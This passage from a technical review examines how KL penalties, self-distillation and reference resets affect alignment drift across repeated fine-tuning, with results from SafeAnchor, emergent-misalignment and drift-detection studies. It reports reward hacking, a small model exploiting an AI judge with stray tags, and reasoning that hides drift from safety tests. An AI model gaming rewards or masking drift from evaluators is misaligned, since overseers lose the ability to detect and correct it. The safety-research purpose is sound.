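L(θ) = KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_φ(·|x, c) )

The paper derives the method with this direction but reports that putting the teacher first worked better in practice. Unlike a reference penalty, the loss has no separate term for distance from the original model, so the trained model stays close only if the demonstration does not change the teacher too much. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% when given the demonstration. As a teacher, it was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised training.

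The table shows accuracy in percent after training on one task. The older tasks are six general benchmarks, of which TruthfulQA is one.

| Training | New task | Older tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | – | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| Tool use, supervised | 63.2 | 56.0 | 37.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 70.6 | 65.4 | 47.3 |
| Science, supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 36.8 |
| Science, SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 46.5 |
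| Medicine, supervised | 35.5 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
| Medicine, SDFT | 40.2 | 65.4 | 47.3 |

They then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised training, each skill declined as soon as the next task began. They had chosen every method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, a practice that Joshi and colleagues criticize. When Joshi and colleagues trained on science and then tool use, supervised training with gentler settings for the second task retained science and general abilities about as well as SDFT.

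### Results over longer sequences

Later tests of self-distillation have had mixed results. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of tasks. SDFT forgot less than supervised training when pathology followed science and when financial questions followed pathology. But when science followed financial questions, the model lost 20.0 points on the financial questions.

Wang and colleagues tested a related method, SDPO, whose teacher receives a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition maths rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Tool use ended at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed after the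 third task. GRPO, run without a KL penalty, learned more slowly but ended above the original model in every category.

This is a serious counterexample to the idea that on-policy data is enough, but some of the damage may come from SDPO's learning rate, which was ten times GRPO's. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, learning rates had a large effect on forgetting.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to expect self-distillation to drift further than reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward gives all correct answers the same score, whereas a teacher shown one particular solution favours answers like it. In the maths example, suppose the demonstration uses trial and error and the teacher follows it 90% of the time. The teacher's target is then 1.87 nats from the original model, about twice the necessary 0.92. They prove that this excess equals the KL divergence between the teacher's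 target and the closest target with the same success rate.

One remedy is to limit how far the hint can move the teacher. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) caps the change at 0.1 nats in a task about finding routes through a network of states. In one run, the first hint could raise the probability of the right step from 4.9% to only 17.2%.

*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) uses SDFT to repair forgetting after it has happened. After a model had learned four tasks in a row, SDFT brought its science score back up by 15.3 points, to 75.1%, with little harm to the other three tasks.

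### Frozen and moving teachers

The teacher in self-distillation may not be an aligned reference. In SDFT, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and each step mixes in 1% to 5% of the student's current weights. At 2%, the original weights make up 13% of the average after 100 steps and under 2% after 200. If the student's refusals weaken, the teacher's will probably weaken soon after.

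Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher, which was stable but taught the new task less well because it did not improve as the student learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. In reasoning experiments, *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) found that every way of refreshing the teacher did substantially better than freezing it.

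The results differ when the aim is to transfer safety. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen teacher to extend a model's existing safeguards to languages in which it is less safe. Mixing 1% of the student into the teacher at each step reduced general ability, and mixing in 5% made both safety and general ability collapse. A frozen teacher also doesn't necessarily limit how safe the student can become. In *EOPSA* (2026), students trained with a frozen teacher achieved 103% and 137% of the teacher's safety gain.

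The method in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) is the closest to a penalty toward an aligned reference. It uses two frozen teachers to repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged its alignment. The original aligned model is the teacher on harmful prompts, and the damaged model, which still has the new skill, is the teacher on the new task's prompts. This way, no single reference has to supply both the old refusals and the new skill, but the method depends on having harmful prompts that cover the damage to alignment.

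Frozen teachers can also restore general abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues included a baseline that starts with supervised training, then uses on-policy distillation from the original model on general prompts. After training on the tool task, the distillation step raised the average on older tasks from 56.0% to 63.7%, and TruthfulQA from 37.5% to 49.1%, slightly above the original model's score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a variant in which the student responds to a prompt that pressures it, while the frozen teacher receives the same prompt with the pressure removed.

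### How much of this concerns alignment

Most of these experiments measured general ability. Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested skills and knowledge. *RL's Razor* and the SDFT paper both include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but neither measured refusals. The drop of around ten points on TruthfulQA after supervised training is a real loss of truthfulness by that measure, but a developer can't infer from it whether the model would also help with a dangerous request.

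Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, one of disguised harmful requests and one of refusals, among the five that make up their averages. Joshi and colleagues used the same two among nine. With nine categories, a 27-point fall in refusals lowers the average by only three points, so a small drop in the average can accompany a large loss of safety. The near-zero drops for GRPO are more reassuring, since a large loss of safety would have needed an equally large gain elsewhere to cancel it.

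*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) measured harmfulness directly. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems left it essentially unchanged, while supervised training reliably increased it. But the reinforcement learning included an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how much on-policy sampling alone would have achieved. The paper's explanation also depends on the reward being largely unrelated to whether responses are unsafe, which is plausible for maths.

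A reward that favours unsafe responses removes that protection. Under the flawed reward from the earlier refusal example, even the closest policy that always earns the reward answers every harmful request, and without a penalty, nothing in on-policy training stops the model before it reaches that policy.

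## How small changes add up over many regularized updates

A penalty makes an update smaller but does not prevent it, so each cycle usually moves the model slightly from where it started. One such change may be harmless, but a deployed model can go through dozens of cycles. Its total drift from the original aligned reference depends mainly on whether every penalty measures distance from that original and whether successive updates push in the same direction.

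*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference geometrically. A fixed reference keeps every cycle's search inside the same ball around the original model, while a rolling reference moves the ball with the model, which limits each step but not the total distance. Many continual-learning algorithms use a rolling reference, according to *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026).

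### Repeated pulls on the weights

Take a single weight that is 0 in the original reference, and a task whose loss is lowest when the weight is 1. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 1, the L2-SP strength is 9, and every cycle brings data with the same optimum, as might happen if users always reward shorter answers. Each cycle then minimizes

½ (θ − 1)² + (9/2) · (θ − θ_ref)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

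θ = θ_ref + 0.1 · (1 − θ_ref)

Each cycle therefore leaves the weight 10% of the way from that cycle's reference to the task optimum. With a fixed reference, θ_ref is always 0, so the weight is 0.1 after every cycle. With a rolling reference, each cycle multiplies the remaining gap by 0.9, so the weight after n cycles is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.41 after five cycles, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after 22.

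A stronger penalty postpones this. With a rolling reference, the developer would need a penalty strength of about 94 to keep the weight at 0.1 after ten cycles, and about 949 to keep it there after a hundred. The strength must grow roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, which the developer may not know in advance. At a strength of 949, each cycle would close only about 0.1% of the gap.

A rolling reference is much less dangerous when the cycles pull the weight in unrelated directions than when the same pull keeps recurring. Suppose each cycle's optimum falls at random around the original weight, at a typical distance of 1. With a rolling reference, the weight becomes an average of past optima in which older ones count for less and less, and its typical distance from the original levels off at 0.23. That is still worse than the 0.1 with a fixed reference, but the weight no longer moves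 most of the way to any one optimum.

In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) proved that the best constant strength for a rolling L2 penalty grows in proportion to T/ln T, where T is the number of tasks. The best penalty for a hundred tasks is therefore about five times as strong as the best penalty for ten. If the tasks have different true weights, the average error under any constant strength eventually rises as tasks are added. Experiments with small neural networks on handwritten digits gave similar results.

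Karpel and colleagues, though, define the best penalty as the one with the lowest average error on all the tasks so far, and give the starting weights no special status. They show that at the best strength, the weights converge to the average of the tasks' true weights. That strength grows as T/ln T, which is slower than the proportional increase needed to hold the model near its starting point. So if the starting weights are those of an aligned model, a penalty that is ideal for learning a long series of tasks would still gradually erase them.

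### Repeated changes to the output probabilities

The same thing happens when the penalty is on outputs. At the optimum of a KL-regularized reward, each response's probability is its probability under the reference times exp(reward/β), rescaled. With a rolling reference, each cycle applies this to the result of the last:

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

π_n ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)/β)

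The rewards from all cycles add up in the exponent. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this for a vision-language model trained in stages. If every cycle uses the same reward r, the exponent is n·r/β, so n cycles at β give the same result as one cycle at β/n. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, prove this equivalence for cycles that reach their optimum exactly. With the flawed reward from the earlier refusal example, one cycle at β = 0.5 raised harmful answers from 1% to 7%. Five rolling cycles at the same β would raise them to 99.6%.

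A weaker reward shows the build-up more gradually. Suppose each cycle favours a bad response by one nat, meaning that its reward is higher by exactly β. Tilting then multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. With a fixed reference, a response that starts at 1% has a probability of 2.7% after every cycle. With a rolling reference, it goes as follows:

| Cycle | Probability of the bad response | Reverse KL from the previous model | Reverse KL from the original |
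|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

Each of the five cycles moves the model by at most 0.12 nats, and the steps sum to 0.31 nats, but the final model is 2.09 nats from the original. KL divergences between successive models don't generally add up to the divergence between the first and last. A developer who logged only the KL from the previous model and summed the values would underestimate the total change by a factor of nearly seven.

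When Zhang and Zhang trained models on mathematics, the average score on five benchmarks was 32.96 with a fixed reference and 46.58 when they regularly replaced the reference with the current model, which left the model freer to change. They measured only mathematics, but a penalty that lets a model gain this much from a reward for correct answers would presumably also let it exploit a flaw in the reward.

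The drawback of a fixed reference is that the model can lose what it learned in earlier cycles. At its optimum, the model after cycle n is π₀ · exp(r_n/β), rescaled, which does not depend on the earlier rewards. If the first cycle teaches the model to cite sources and the second rewards only working code, the model goes back to citing sources as often as the original did. To keep the earlier learning, the developer has to include its reward in later cycles as well. Adding all n rewards at the same β gives exactly the exponent that a rolling reference would have produced. So a fixed reference limits drift only if the combined reward stays small relative to β.

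Real training differs from this ideal case because it starts from the latest model and stops before the optimum. Some earlier learning and some earlier drift therefore survive under a fixed reference. The path training takes can also affect the result in ways the exponents alone don't capture. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference led training to flatter optima, where the learned reward was more accurate.

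Mistakes can also carry over. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preference data distorts a model that then becomes the next cycle's reference, the distortion enters the next objective and can grow. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, saw a similar effect over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model. They retrained the reward model each round on preferences from a larger model that stood in for human judges. Restarting every round from the same initial model was robust but limited the gains. When they carried the policy forward instead, it often failed to recover after exploiting the reward model in an early round. Their KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so this is better evidence about inherited mistakes than about the effect of a substantial penalty.

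### Adding up KL budgets

A KL penalty also implies a KL budget for each cycle, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains. The reference has a KL of zero, and the optimum must score at least as high as the reference on reward minus β times KL. The KL therefore can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β. If β is 0.1 and a cycle raises the average reward by 0.001, the model has moved at most 0.01 nats.

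To see what ten such cycles add up to, use the local approximation KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F the Fisher matrix. For changes Δ₁ to Δ₁₀, the total is

½ (ΣΔᵢ)ᵀ F (ΣΔᵢ) = Σᵢ ½ ΔᵢᵀFΔᵢ + Σ_{i<j} ΔᵢᵀFΔⱼ

The first sum is the total of the ten budgets, or 0.1 nats. The second depends on how much the changes overlap. If they are unrelated, the second sum is close to zero and the total stays near 0.1. If all ten are identical, each of the 45 pairs adds 0.02, which brings the total to 1.0. In general, drift measured in KL grows in proportion to the number of cycles when the changes are unrelated, and to the square of that number when they all point in the same direction.

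Even a slight overlap matters eventually. If each pair overlaps a tenth as much as identical changes would, ten cycles come to 0.19 nats, which is not much worse than 0.1. A hundred cycles come to 10.9 nats, compared with 1.0 for unrelated changes. (A figure of 10.9 is far outside the range where the approximation holds, so it shows only that the overlap comes to dominate.)

Updates on medical, legal and coding data could all push the model partly the same way, despite having little in common, if each tends to pull it back toward its pretrained behaviour. Bach and colleagues build on the hypothesis that fine-tuning tends to do this to aligned models, because pretraining used vastly more data than alignment did. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless examples with either very large or middling gradients. The large-gradient examples left the model closer to the pretrained one (a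 KL of 0.51, against 0.68 for the middling-gradient examples) and further from the aligned one (0.14, against 0.06). Their evidence on the direction of the gradients was weaker, and they call it preliminary.

The local approximation fails when the total change is large, even if every step is small. The earlier two-outcome model answers a harmful request 1% of the time. If each cycle uses its whole budget of 0.01 nats of reverse KL to answer more often, the exact answer rate is 2.7% after one cycle, 18% after five and 50% after ten. The final model is then 1.63 nats from the original, not the 1.0 that the approximation predicts. The approximation is wrong because it keeps using the Fisher information computed at the reference, which is also why EWC fails with very consistent refusals. If the same budget were measured from a fixed reference, the answer rate could not go above 2.7%.

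The √(KL/2) bound that Luo and colleagues applied to rewards holds without the approximation. At 0.01 nats, it limits the change in the probability of any behaviour to about 7 percentage points. That limit holds for any number of cycles if the reference is fixed, but changes can add up under a rolling reference, so the limit after ten cycles is about 71 points. All these figures apply to the prompts on which the developer measures the KL.

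### SafeAnchor over three and five updates

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report the most detailed experiment on safety across successive updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then computer code, using 5,000 examples and three passes for each. A second run added finance and science. Their safety score averages the model's percentage scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from social bias on the BBQ test.

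SafeAnchor combines several safeguards:

1. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix for the LoRA weights on 500 safety examples and keeps the most sensitive directions, about eight per layer.
2. During training, it removes most of the task gradient that lies along those directions. The filtering is less strict in layers where safety seems to matter less.
3. It adds a forward KL penalty, measured on the safety examples.
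4. After each domain, it tests refusals on 200 other harmful requests. If the score has fallen by more than 5%, it trains briefly on a mixture of safety and task data.
5. It recomputes the sensitive directions on the updated model and merges them with the old ones.

They compared this with plain LoRA, with mixing in 10% safety data, and with SafeGrad, which removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety training. These are the safety scores after each domain:

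| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain LoRA, the losses grew from 13.1 points in the first update to 17.9 in the third, then shrank. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the later decline in losses to refusals approaching a floor. The order of the first three domains made little difference. Across all six orders, plain LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 and SafeAnchor between 83.9 and 85.2. SafeAnchor learned the three domains almost as well as plain LoRA, with an average score of 61.4 compared with 62.7.

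They tested EWC only over three domains. It ended at 52.1, recovering less than a fifth of what plain LoRA lost, with a domain score of 59.4. Part of the problem may be that they recomputed its Fisher information for each domain, since an estimate made on a model that has already lost some of its refusals protects the weights that matter to that weaker model. The pattern was similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with final scores of 39.2 for plain LoRA, 48.8 for EWC and 82.6 for SafeAnchor.

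The KL penalty contributed little to SafeAnchor's result. Filtering the gradients raised the safety score after three domains from about 44 to 82.4. Adding the penalty raised it by another 1.3 points, and the test-and-repair step added 1.5. Using reverse KL instead of forward KL lowered the score by 1.8 points. The penalty measures divergence from the model at the end of the previous domain rather than from the original, so changes made in one domain become part of the reference for the next.

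SafeAnchor's losses were fairly steady, at 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points. A rolling reference under a constant pull would produce roughly this pattern, but so would several other things. The ablation did not include a penalty toward the original model. If the losses continued at the same rate, the score would be about 72 after ten updates.

Some of the numbers in the SafeAnchor paper are puzzling. An average of 91.4 over the three tests requires a TruthfulQA score of at least 74, even with perfect scores on the other two. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Shenfeld and colleagues used for self-distillation scored 47.9 before training, although results on this test depend on the grading. The repair results are harder to explain, because the SafeAnchor paper reports that every repaired model ended above the threshold of 86.8, yet the average after three domains was 85.2. The threshold may apply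 to a different score, but the paper uses 91.4 as the starting value for both. The large gap between SafeAnchor and plain LoRA is probably real despite these problems, but differences of one or two points are less reliable.

Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that they tested only models of about seven billion parameters, used only LoRA, and tried only one ordering of their five domains. They expect larger models to revert more strongly to their pretrained behaviour. A longer sequence of domains might use up the directions that are safe to change, although they saw no sign of this after five.

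Very few experiments on alignment go beyond five updates. Bach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on four tasks in a row. Attacks on the model then succeeded 16.6% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% of the time when they filtered out the examples with large gradients. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds. The analysis by Karpel and colleagues covers sequences of any length, but only for linear regression. Composer's owners have retrained it every five hours, which amounts to five updates in about a day.

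### When a later stage drops the penalty

These calculations assume that every cycle includes the penalty, but a customer who fine-tunes the model or a team that adds a quick final round of training may leave it out. At the end of a penalized update, the task loss usually still has a slope, which the penalty balances. In the one-weight example, the model stops at 0.1, where the task gradient toward 1 is still 90% of its original size. Ten steps of gradient descent on the same data, with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, would take it to 0.69.

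Kaczér and colleagues report earlier work in which emergent misalignment spread after minimal further training without the KL penalty, which points to a similar weakness. They also relay a possible reason, that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment on one topic and is more stable. If so, the penalty may keep the misalignment to one topic, and training would make it general as soon as the penalty is removed.

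Their own experiments show how much bad behaviour can remain under a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. A KL penalty of strength 0.1 reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, but on medical questions the share fell only from 51.7% to 35.8%. A safety test of general questions would have found almost nothing wrong with the penalized model.

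The account of the relapse does not specify the data or the number of training steps, so it's unclear whether harmless training would be enough to cause it. Until this is known, a developer who drops the penalty should probably test the model again after even a short round of training.

### Measuring drift across update cycles

The simplest precaution is to compare every new model with the original reference as well as with its predecessor. Bach and colleagues, for example, define drift relative to the original. To track drift in outputs, a developer can keep a fixed set of prompts and record the KL from the original after each cycle. If the KL grows about tenfold over ten cycles, the updates are probably moving the model in unrelated directions. Growth closer to a hundredfold suggests that the updates are moving it in the same direction.

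Differences in behaviour are harder to measure, because a model gives different answers each time and the AI judge that scores them makes mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats this as a calibration problem. Its instrument has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions that test whether the model turns down resources or influence it doesn't need, and the second has 30 that test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six paraphrases. The third set has 35 harmful requests.

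Kaplan sampled every model twice to check how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. On the first set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the AI judge, so extra questions would improve precision more than a better judge would.

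To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan next fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 pieces of medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers on the first set of questions changed, in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
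|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model appeared unchanged until 90% of the data was harmful, although the same weights had clearly drifted at 50% when tested with reasoning off. In the model trained on 75% harmful data, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. If drift builds up over update cycles in the same way, a team that tests only with reasoning on could see many good results and then a sudden failure. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

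The test's limited sensitivity is another reason to compare the model with the original. With reasoning on, the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3.2 points. If each cycle made the model one point worse, a comparison with the previous model would detect the change only about 14% of the time, while a comparison with the original after five cycles would detect the total drift about 99% of the time. Reliably detecting a single one-point step would take about 300 questions instead of 30. The test using harmful requests is much less sensitive, with a smallest detectable drift of 11 to 23 points, so a steady refusal rate on a short list of requests is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

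Comparing an updated model with the original doesn't identify the cause of the drift, because even training on correct medical advice made the models refuse less. Refusals fell by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan therefore compares each model with one trained the same way on harmless data. Over many cycles, a developer would want both comparisons, one to measure the total drift and one to measure the part due to questionable data. The judge also has to stay the same throughout, since its biases cancel only if it scores both models. Saving every reply lets the developer rescore old and new models if the judge changes.

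Refusal rates can also stay level while a model becomes more fragile. Bach and colleagues use a score called VISAGE, which averages how well a model's refusals hold up under random changes to its weights. They describe safety as a basin with sharp edges, where refusals collapse abruptly once the weights leave the basin. After one round of fine-tuning on harmless examples, Llama's score fell from 67.7 to 52.8. Tracking this score across cycles could give earlier warning than counting refusals, but it requires testing many altered copies of the model.

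Successive model releases don't all drift in the same direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared releases in four families of models that accept both text and images. Attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For the GPT models, it rose by 18% on requests that included images but fell by 4% on text alone, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement. These changes don't measure how well reference penalties work, because new releases can differ in much more than one round of fine-tuning.

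Kaplan's instrument has not yet been tested on a real sequence of updates. The experiments used single fine-tunes of two small models, only in conversation, and did not include a model that hides its drift on purpose. Scores for the same model also varied by up to about three points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the instrument can detect. A team that compares this month's model with scores recorded a year ago could mistake a difference between servers for drift, so it should rerun the original model alongside the new one.

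## Whether to keep the reference fixed or replace it

A fixed reference limits total drift, but it also ties the model to the abilities it had when its developers saved the reference. With a rolling reference, developers loosen that tie by replacing the reference at the end of every cycle. They can also replace it only when they see a reason to. Most of the evidence for such resets comes from reinforcement learning on maths, code and summaries, where the aim is to raise scores rather than preserve refusals.

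### Resets in a long training run

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using GRPO with a KL penalty to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The training set had about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic and instruction-following. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. To address this, the team used a "hard reset", which makes a recent copy of the model the new reference and clears the optimizer's running averages.

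They did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving, not at fixed intervals. Training took eight runs:

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything but instruction-following, responses up to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose further |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself |
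| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Slightly shorter responses, then a plateau |
| 6–7 | 32 responses per problem instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores rose again |
| 8 | Responses up to about 16,000 tokens, 16 per problem | Small gains on hard maths, larger gains elsewhere |

The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the original in maths, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tags. These gains come from the whole recipe, not the resets alone, and none of the benchmarks tested safety. The direct evidence for resets is narrower. When the team simply extended run 1, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset got training going again. But the optimizer changed along with the reference, so it's unclear which of the two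 helped.

It is a little surprising that the KL term could dominate at all, because with a penalty strength of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01 points. The cause may be the k3 estimate that NVIDIA put in the loss, which grows with the ratio of the reference's probability to the current model's. If that ratio is 10,000 for some sample, k3 is about 9,990 and the penalty is about 1.0, as much as the entire reward for a correct maths answer. A few such samples could produce the sudden KL spikes that the team saw. If they did, a better estimate might have made some of the resets unnecessary.

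### The case for dropping the penalty

Some developers would solve the problem by removing the penalty. They argue that a model learning to reason at length naturally moves far from where it began, so penalizing distance obstructs training. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

NVIDIA answers that the argument often applies to models without supervised fine-tuning. Its own starting model could already reason coherently, and a small penalty kept training stable and responses diverse.

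Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that whether to keep the reference fixed or replace it depends heavily on where the reward comes from. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with either a rule that checked the final answer or an AI judge that scored it. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
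| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the penalty was useless or harmful, although its strength had not been tuned for these tasks. With the judge, the larger model did far worse after training without the penalty than it had before training. The judge was given the correct answer, but it was a small model, and the smaller Qwen model learned to exploit it with stray brackets and invented HTML tags when trained without a penalty.

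Gradient regularization, the paper's own alternative, penalizes the size of the reward's gradient instead of the distance from a reference. It gave the best accuracy in all four settings. But it doesn't limit how far the model can move, so it guards against exploitation of the reward but not against drift in behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Similarly, a rule for checking maths answers doesn't reward refusing a dangerous request, however hard the rule is to fool.

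### How a fixed reference can stall learning

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure a model by its response coverage, the average number of responses it must write to produce one with the highest possible reward. Lower coverage is better, and a model that gives the best response 20% of the time has a coverage of 5.

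One would expect coverage to improve as the average reward rises, but it can get worse. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a nearly perfect response has a reward of 0.99 and a probability of 60%, and a huge number of bad responses with zero reward share the other 20%. Each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for a response's score is

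π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The average reward is 0.794, so the gradient is 0.041 for the best response and 0.118 for the nearly perfect one. Training raises the nearly perfect response's score almost three times as fast because that response is more common. By the time the bad responses have fallen to 1.3%, the nearly perfect response is at 96.7% and the best one is at 2%. The average reward has risen to 0.98, but coverage has gone from 5 to 50. The gradient for the best response has also shrunk about ninetyfold, so that response recovers very slowly.

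A KL penalty toward the original model does little to prevent the shift. The whole shift is 0.38 nats, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.004, while the reward rises by 0.18. A much larger β would prevent the shift, but it would also keep the model from getting close to the best possible reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any small ε, there is a problem on which the original model has a coverage of at most 6, but coverage becomes exponentially large in 1/√ε during gradient ascent before the policy settles within ε of the best average reward. The result holds for exact gradients and for any strength of KL penalty toward the original model.

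Their remedy combines a strong penalty with repeated resets of the reference. If training solves every round exactly, exponential tilting gives the best response the largest boost each time, so its probability never falls. After T rounds, the average reward is within β · ln(C)/T of the best possible, where C is the original model's coverage. Each round is easy to solve because it stays close to its reference, and the resets let the small improvements add up.

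Real training solves each round only approximately, and the theorem for that case requires the approximation to be very accurate. With a coverage of 6, rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 and ten rounds, every round must end within about 0.000008 nats of its exact solution. The theorem then guarantees an average reward within 0.25 of the best. It also guarantees that, for at least 72% of prompts, every model in the sequence gives a best response at least half as often as the original did. To show that an algorithm such as a simplified PPO can meet these conditions, Huang and colleagues assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of frozen features and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. They expect the idea to hold more widely and point out that the training methods behind the DeepSeek and Kimi models also update the reference.

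The theorem is about reward, so it guarantees only that the model can still find high-reward responses. If the reward is flawed and a harmful answer scores highest, that answer is the "best response" whose probability the resets preserve and increase. The probability of a lower-reward refusal tends to zero over the rounds, however reliably the original model refused. A developer worried about alignment could almost read the result as a warning, because resets remove an obstacle to maximizing the reward that sometimes also prevents harmful answers.

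### Whether a reset is more than a weaker penalty

In the exact solution, n rounds with resets at strength β give the same result as one round at β/n, so resetting the reference might only weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and a smaller one trained on its preferences supplied the reward, which let them compare the training reward with the "true" score. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

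| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference helped three of the four models a great deal. Lowering β instead did not match resets at any value tried. Another schedule kept the first reference and divided β by two in the second iteration, by three in the third, and so on. This would give the same model as resets after every iteration if training reached its optimum each time. In practice, it did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

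In another run, Ackermann and colleagues compared β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without, settings that should have the same optimum after five iterations. At that point, the two models had about the same learned reward, but the one trained with resets had a clearly higher true score. Resets therefore changed what the model learned as well as how far it could move. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset keeps the model near the good region found in the last iteration, whereas a weaker penalty still pulls it toward the start and lets it drift in every other direction. The learned reward became more accurate only after it had stopped rising, so resetting at the first plateau would have lost much of the benefit.

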